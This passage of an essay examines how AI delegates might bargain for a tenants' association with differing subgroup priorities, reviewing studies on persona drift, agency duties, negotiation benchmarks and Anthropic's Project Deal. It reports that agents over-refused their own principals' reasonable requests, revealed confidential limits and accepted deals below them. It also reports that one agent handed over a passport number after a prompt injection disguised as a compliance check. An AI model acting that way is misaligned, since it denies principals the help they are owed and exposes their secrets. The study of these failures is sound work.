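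A delegate like Mistral's Hegemon could have a drift score of zero, since it starts far from the people it speaks for and stays there. The committee would notice the problem only by checking how far the delegate was from the group at the start. Holding firm also had no visible effect on the outcome. The constitutions covered the same mix of themes with or without a Hegemon, since one vote in six could not block anything. If the pensioners have one delegate among six, its loyalty protects them only when the procedure also records dissent or gives them some other power.

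### The cost of holding a delegate in place

Reminders are the usual remedy for drift, on the theory that the original instruction loses influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Li and colleagues. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which a model (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Four model judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the model had almost stopped behaving like the character.

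Repeating the full persona slowed the decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. Sending these only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. The decline slowed by 87 percent when the monitor instead wrote a specific correction, such as which behavior had become too weak. In the tenants' case, the monitor would tell the delegate that it has stopped mentioning the pensioners' condition on rent, instead of telling it to remember whom it represents.

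However, these reminders pull the model back toward its own early behavior, which was not compared with that of real students. If the delegate's first portrayal of the pensioners is a caricature, reminders will preserve it. They also pull the delegate back regardless of whether it has drifted from its position or changed it in response to a good argument.

The main objection to anchoring a delegate is that it cannot deliberate if it cannot change its position. The restated line that stopped the Korean agents from drifting from their positions also stopped nearly all of them from learning anything. Burke made the same complaint about binding instructions, although a human representative can at least break them.

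Anchoring can also make agreement harder without persuading the other agents. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested populations in which up to a tenth of the agents were stubborn. The rest hardly moved toward the stubborn agents' view, but the population reached consensus much less often. The consensus rate fell from 91 percent to 70 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 100 percent to zero for a Llama model. Whether that is bad depends on who was right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups of models did better when members followed a better-informed majority and worse when they followed a misinformed one.

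A committee can't detect an anchored delegate by reading what it writes, because a delegate can discuss an objection courteously and at length with no chance of changing its position. When two model judges scored GPT-6-sol's debates, rooms where no agent had changed its mind scored slightly higher on justification and much higher on respect than rooms where 47 percent of agents had. Agents in the rooms without changes also responded to each other more often and were more likely to give reasons for both sides.

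The tenants could use the mandate to set the limits they have voted on, such as no rent rise without a lift, and leave the delegate's beliefs about costs, noise and building work open to evidence. If new evidence, such as a surveyor's report that the building can't carry a lift, makes a limit pointless, the delegate should bring that limit back to the tenants, since changing the mandate is up to them.

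To test whether a delegate distinguishes arguments that move real pensioners from those that don't, the committee needs one of each, such as the surveyor's report and a remark from the landlord that other buildings manage without a lift. It would show each argument to some pensioners and, in separate runs, to the delegate, and add a run in which the delegate sees neither. Suppose the report lowers the pensioners' average score by 1.5 points and the remark lowers it by 0.1. A delegate whose score falls by 0.8 each time responds too much to the remark and too little to the report, even though its average change matches the pensioners'.

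## Does a delegate bargain for what its members care about?

Bargaining means giving up one thing to get another. If the committee asks the tenants whether they want lower rent, quicker repairs and a lift, most of them will say yes to all three. The landlord won't grant all three, so the delegate also needs to know how much each demand matters to members and which ones they would never give up. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI delegate bargains well for a group whose members have different priorities. Researchers have tested delegates that act for one person, and many of those gave away secrets, exceeded their authority or got worse prices than a better model did.

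### Two deals with almost the same average

Suppose the committee has each member divide 100 points among the three demands. With 100 points written as 1, the average weights are:

| | Rent | Repairs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age members | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pensioners | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let $w_{g,k}$ be the weight that subgroup $g$ puts on demand $k$, and $x_k$ the share of that demand that a deal wins. The subgroup's payoff is

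$$U_g = \sum_k w_{g,k}\, x_k,$$

which is 0 if the landlord refuses everything and 1 if he grants everything. Deal A wins all of the rent demand, half of the repairs and no lift, so the pensioners' payoff is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.30$. Deal B wins 90 percent of the rent demand, no repairs and the lift.

| | Working-age members | Pensioners | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
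| Deal A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.725 |
| Deal B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.7375 |

A committee that saw only the last column would have no good reason to prefer either deal. But Deal B is worth more than twice as much to the pensioners as Deal A, while working-age members lose only 0.07 by accepting it.

A small mistake about priorities can lead the delegate to the wrong deal. Suppose it believes that the pensioners' weights are 0.3 for rent, 0.2 for repairs and 0.5 for the lift. It then estimates the average payoff as 0.740 for Deal A and 0.736 for Deal B, so it signs Deal A. Across the whole association, its weight for the lift is 0.16, while the true weight is 0.175. Hardly any test of the association's overall priorities would catch an error that small. A test of the pensioners' priorities is more likely to catch it, because the error there is 0.1.

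The payoff formula makes the strong assumption that winning every demand is worth as much to a tenant who would like a nicer-looking stairwell as to one who can't leave her flat. It also assumes that the value of meeting one demand doesn't depend on which others are met, although repairing the stairs matters less once there is a lift.

Weights also imply that a large enough gain on one issue can make up for a loss on any other. A working-age member with these weights would give up the lift for any gain of more than a seventh of the rent demand. If the pensioners would refuse every deal without a lift, the committee has to write that into the mandate as a limit, which rules out Deal A whatever its payoff. The committee should also state in the mandate which offers the delegate may accept by itself and which it must bring back.

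Many people would struggle to divide 100 points sensibly. The committee could instead show members pairs of deals and ask which they prefer. For example, one deal might meet the full rent demand but include no lift, while the other meets nine-tenths of the demand and includes a lift. The committee would then give the delegate some of the members' answers, have it predict the rest, and score its predictions separately for pensioners and working-age members.

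### A class that sent its agents to vote

A class at Stanford's business school shows what can happen when delegates know the opinions of their principals (the people they act for) but not their priorities. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), which the instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes how thirty undergraduates voted on ten real shareholder proposals. A week later, each student explained their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agent then voted on the same proposals.

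On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62 percent of the time. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked for the ten questions Claude thought she would find hardest, and the other had told Claude to argue with his answers.

The class compared its 62 percent result only with a coin flip, which would score 50 percent. A much better baseline is an agent that always votes with the class majority. Its score equals the average size of the majority, so it would beat the students' agents if the proposals split the class 65 to 35 on average. The class also didn't compare the result with the model's default votes or with how consistently students repeat their own votes. Without these comparisons, the result doesn't show that the agents learned anything about individual students.

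The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The article puts the chance of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents guessed at random. But if each of thirty agents had a 62 percent chance of getting any vote right, the chance of two or more perfect scores would be roughly 1 in 40. The two students' interview methods may be good, but the class would have to try them on more people to find out.

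The following week, the agents met in a simulated legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make speeches and buy or sell votes. The software enforced every deal, and the students could watch but not step in.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this matched his preferences well, though according to the article it may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against its student on every proposal and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents spent tokens on votes that were already on their side.

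*Training AI to Govern for Us* concludes that an agent has to know what its principal would fight for, what she would trade and where she would refuse to yield, and that almost none of these agents did. The earlier test could not have revealed this gap because it counted a student's "yes" the same whether she felt strongly about the proposal or barely cared. The class ran the legislature only once, with tokens that were worthless outside it, so the experiment can't show how common such failures would be when the stakes are real.

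### Five duties to a single principal

Human agents have negotiated for other people for centuries, and the law has rules for them. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned five duties from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law, into automatic checks. Applied to the tenants, they would look like this:

| Duty | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Signing a deal worse than the association's limit |
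| Obedience | Accepting an offer that the committee had asked to see first |
| Confidentiality | Telling the landlord the highest rent that members would pay |
| Candor | Asking the committee to approve a figure the landlord never offered |
| Diligence | Giving up when the landlord's agent refuses, without going to his manager |

The test pairs each of 252 situations, such as refunds and rental deposits, with seven versions of the other side's tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. In a typical mandate, the delegate might be allowed to accept \$300 or more, but have to ask the principal about offers from \$250 to \$300 and refuse anything lower. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal raises the minimum partway through the talks.

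The main score, faithful success, requires a delegate to reach the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. The right outcome is a deal within the mandate if one is possible, and no deal otherwise. Liu reports candor and diligence separately.

The other side follows fixed rules, which makes it possible to put a price on a careless sentence. If the delegate reveals its limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and won't improve on it. Let $v$ be the value of the deal, $r$ the limit and $v^*$ the best value that a faithful delegate could reach. The delegate's surplus is

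$$\frac{v-r}{v^*-r}.$$

With a limit of \$250 and a best possible result of \$350, a deal at \$320 has a surplus of 0.7. Liu wrote a simple rule-based program that averaged a surplus of 0.70 and achieved faithful success in 92 percent of the test scenarios. When he added one sentence that revealed the limit, the program's surplus fell to zero.

He then tested 17 models with downloadable weights. Five of them show the range:

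| Model | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit | Accepted a deal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 70% | 48% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 3% |

Most models obeyed the limit far more reliably than they kept it secret. Across all 17 models, 48 percent of the agreements involved a breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality, so a signed deal is weak evidence that the delegate did its job. After a principal raised the minimum, 13 percent of the agreements met only the old one. The tenants would run this risk if they held a new vote during the talks.

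The most damaging tactic was prompt injection, in which the other side hides an instruction to the model in an ordinary message. It raised the share of scenarios with a breach by 16 percentage points. In one case, the other side used a fake compliance check to ask for the customer's address and passport number, and Gemma-4-12B gave both.

These results probably don't describe the best delegates available in late 2026. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and he ran the models he did test with reasoning off or set low. The fixed opponent is also harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a known limit. The results do show that some protections belong outside the model. With Qwen3.5-9B, code that blocked unauthorized acceptances removed nearly all unauthorized deals. It didn't prevent disclosure, because it didn't check the messages.

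### Loyal or merely unhelpful

A delegate that refuses to discuss anything will never leak a secret, but it also won't get its members anything they want. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) therefore counts excessive refusal as a failure alongside disloyalty. Li works at Pine AI, whose product handles phone disputes for customers.

In one of Li and Shi's examples, a woman is selling a car for \$15,000 and would accept \$12,000, but she has told her agent to keep that private. A buyer asks for her lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of \$11,500. The agent gives in to the pressure, accepts less than her minimum, and signals that she is eager to sell by saying she seems "pretty motivated". Li and Shi also test whether agents put secrets into documents they draft, reveal third parties' secrets, or refuse reasonable requests from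 their own principal.

Nine of the 13 models tested, including versions of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek, failed in fewer than 20 percent of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46 percent. GPT-5-mini failed in 54 percent, GPT-5 in 71 percent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 percent, almost always because they refused too much. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and OpenAI's newer models may behave differently.

Li and Shi then wrote a prompt with seven rules. One is to treat the other side as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify. Another is to decline without naming what is being withheld, since "I can't share her medical history" reveals that there is one. With these rules, Qwen3-32B's failure rate on its first run fell from 25 to 12 percent, but the models that already refused too much generally got worse. The rules also made an agent treat its own principal with suspicion, and it wrongly refused the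 principal's requests in 9 of 12 special tests. Labeling each message with its sender reduced this to 3.

None of the methods Li and Shi tried, including further training of small models, reduced both leaks and refusals to a low level. Liu saw the same trade-off when he gave their rules to Qwen3.5-9B. It committed fewer breaches, but the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent, and faithful success fell by 7 points. Li and Shi think the trade-off is structural, but their training experiments used only models with 8 billion parameters, so it could also reflect what models of that size can learn. They point to a larger example from Anthropic, which dropped some training in business skills and resistance to adversaries before releasing Claude Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest than its predecessor, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

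### Worse deals that people didn't notice

In Project Deal, an office marketplace run by Anthropic, AI agents traded real goods for real money on behalf of participants. As a hidden experiment, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Agents closed deals without consulting anyone. Participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus market, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

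People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did worse than those represented by Opus. For the same item, an Opus agent got \$2.68 more when selling and paid \$2.45 less when buying, and the median price in the market was \$12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for \$65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for \$38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

Participants then rated individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

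The participants may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. Even so, the tenants can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether their delegate bargained well. The pensioners would notice that they had no lift, but they wouldn't know that a better delegate could have won one at the same rent.

The choice of model mattered more than instructions about bargaining style. Some participants asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way and others asked them to bargain hard, but instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those participants had set. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent learned its user's taste but not what he needed, so it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

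A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much an agent learns about its user from a short conversation. Employees gave away books through Claude agents and also ranked ten books themselves. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Ranking the books by general popularity would be a harder baseline. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

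Some agents also sacrificed their users' preferences to help others. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times story, reports that agents ordered to be ruthless did slightly better in the book swap. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their users had ranked lower so that everybody would get one. This is kind among colleagues, but a tenants' delegate that did the same for the landlord would be failing its members. The mandate should specify whether the delegate may sacrifice the interests of working-age members to help the pensioners.

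### Tracing each clause to its source

When several groups reach an agreement, a tester can check whose demands ended up in it. *Digital Pantheon*, by Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, does this for simulated coalition talks in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The simulation covers N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, the three parties that formed the real government after the 2019 election. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, trained on the party's manifesto, represented each party. The three models negotiated for four rounds on each of 22 topics, while a second copy of the N-VA model acted as a neutral broker and drafted the agreement.

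A different model, Qwen3.6, then traced every clause back through the parties' opening statements to their manifestos and checked whether the real coalition agreement contained it. The table averages three runs of the talks. The last column shows the points each type of clause earned for the party behind it.

| Source of the clause | Share of clauses | Fully or partly in the real agreement | Points |
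|---|---|---|---|
| One manifesto, intact | 44% | 53% | 3 |
| One manifesto, weakened | 14% | 47% | 2 |
| Several manifestos, combined | 14% | 59% | 1 |
| An opening statement, but no manifesto | 7% | 41% | 0 |
| Invented during the talks | 22% | 25% | 0 |

N-VA earned 40 percent of the points, CD&V 32 percent and Open Vld 28 percent, and the order was the same in all three runs. In the real parliament, N-VA had half of the coalition's seats, so the simulation gave it less influence than its size would suggest.

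More than a quarter of the clauses had no source in any manifesto. One set a target of 1.15 percent of national income for education. In a binding contract, such a clause would commit the tenants to something nobody had asked for, so it is worth checking whether each clause has a source even if the committee ignores the points.

The points can be misleading because every clause counts the same. Suppose the tenants' agreement contains the working-age members' full rent demand and five of the pensioners' requests: a handrail, a bench, a brighter lamp, a noticeboard and a new doorbell. The pensioners would get 15 of the 18 points but no lift. Multiplying each clause's points by the weight its subgroup puts on that demand would correct this. The tester also has to look for demands the delegate dropped, as Mahajan did with the Canadian summaries.

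Van Mulders and colleagues did not have people check the model's labels. N-VA's lead may also be partly due to the broker, which was a copy of N-VA's own model. The match with the real agreement is hard to judge without a baseline. The real parties had drawn on the same manifestos, so sentences picked at random from those manifestos might match the agreement just as well.

### From one principal to a whole group

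Failing these tests predicts how a model will represent a group better than passing them does. A model that tells a buyer the lowest price a seller would accept will probably tell a landlord the highest rent the tenants' association would pay. But a model that serves one person faithfully may still fail a group, because the single-person tests depend on conditions that a group may not meet.

Liu's scenarios give the principal a single limit for an acceptable deal, but 1,000 tenants may each have a different one, and a deal that satisfies the association's average can be one that most pensioners would reject. His principals also answer at once when the delegate asks for approval, while the tenants would need a meeting or a committee with the power to decide for them. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is still weighing how often an agent should check back during a negotiation, even for individual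 users, and has explored having users sign a document that sets the agent's task and rules. For an association, the committee would have to sign, and the pensioners might reasonably want a say in which offers come back to them.

Confidentiality changes the most. Suppose the delegate tells the landlord that 850 of the members would settle without a lift. This may help the working-age members get a quick deal on rent, but it destroys the pensioners' bargaining position. A test that treats the association as one principal might record no breach, because the delegate revealed nothing about the association's official limit. Li and Shi's test of third-party confidences comes closest to this problem, but the third parties in their example are other witnesses to an incident, not members who share in a deal.

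Giving every member a separate delegate avoids some of these conflicts of loyalty but creates others. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba as agents for simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget.

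For the tenants, this counts against sending 1,000 delegates to bargain. It isn't conclusive, because a single delegate could raise the association's total payoff and still leave the pensioners with less than their own delegates would have won.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would have real members bargain over an issue, have their delegates bargain over the same issue, and compare the results for each subgroup. The closest published experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. In one of the three games, players could hand any turn to a delegate running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These groups achieved about 62 percent of the highest possible gains, compared with 54 percent for groups without AI in an earlier study. The difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.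 About half of the increase went to players who hadn't delegated but received better offers from those who had.

The experiment leaves out the hardest part of representation, which is finding out what members want. The researchers assigned each player a value for every color, and the delegate could use those numbers directly. The players also had no subgroups with different priorities.

The tenants could fill both gaps with a study. The committee would recruit 30 groups of seven, each with six working-age members and one pensioner, which is close to the association's mix. Before any talks, every member would give an interview for the delegate to use, then privately choose the deal they prefer from each of several pairs. The researchers would calculate each member's weights and limits from these choices and would not show the results to the delegate.

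Each group would then agree on a position and bargain by text with someone playing the landlord, who follows the same written rules about concessions every time. Separately, a delegate would bargain for the same seven people, using only their interviews. The landlord's player would not know whether people or a model had written the messages. A further run would give the delegate the members' true weights. The results might look like this:

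| Who bargains | Working-age payoff | Pensioners' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Delegate with interviews | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Delegate with true weights | 0.78 | 0.57 |

In this invented result, the delegate leaves the pensioners 0.18 worse off, and telling it their true priorities recovers 0.15 of that, so the committee should improve the interviews before paying for a better negotiator. If knowing the priorities had made no difference, the problem would be how the delegate bargains. The controls for drift from the debate experiments would then help show whether the delegate makes the same concessions when the landlord hasn't argued for them.

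The number of groups matters more than the number of people, because everyone in a group gets the same deal. If the difference between the delegate's result and the members' result has a standard deviation of 0.25 across groups, 30 groups give a margin of error of about 0.09. A test of that size can detect a loss of 0.18 for the pensioners, but not a loss of 0.03.

Six working-age members may outvote the one pensioner, so the researchers should also report how close each subgroup came to the best deal the landlord would have accepted, and how often the members and the delegate broke a limit. Members should rate both deals without knowing who negotiated them. Their ratings would test equal payoffs, the standard Jarrett and colleagues proposed, using the members' own judgments instead of a model's predictions.

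The talks also need real stakes, which the Stanford tokens did not provide. The committee could start with something small that the landlord has already agreed to pay for, such as this year's work on the courtyard. It could then pick at random one of the 60 deals struck by the members and by the delegate working from interviews, and carry it out.
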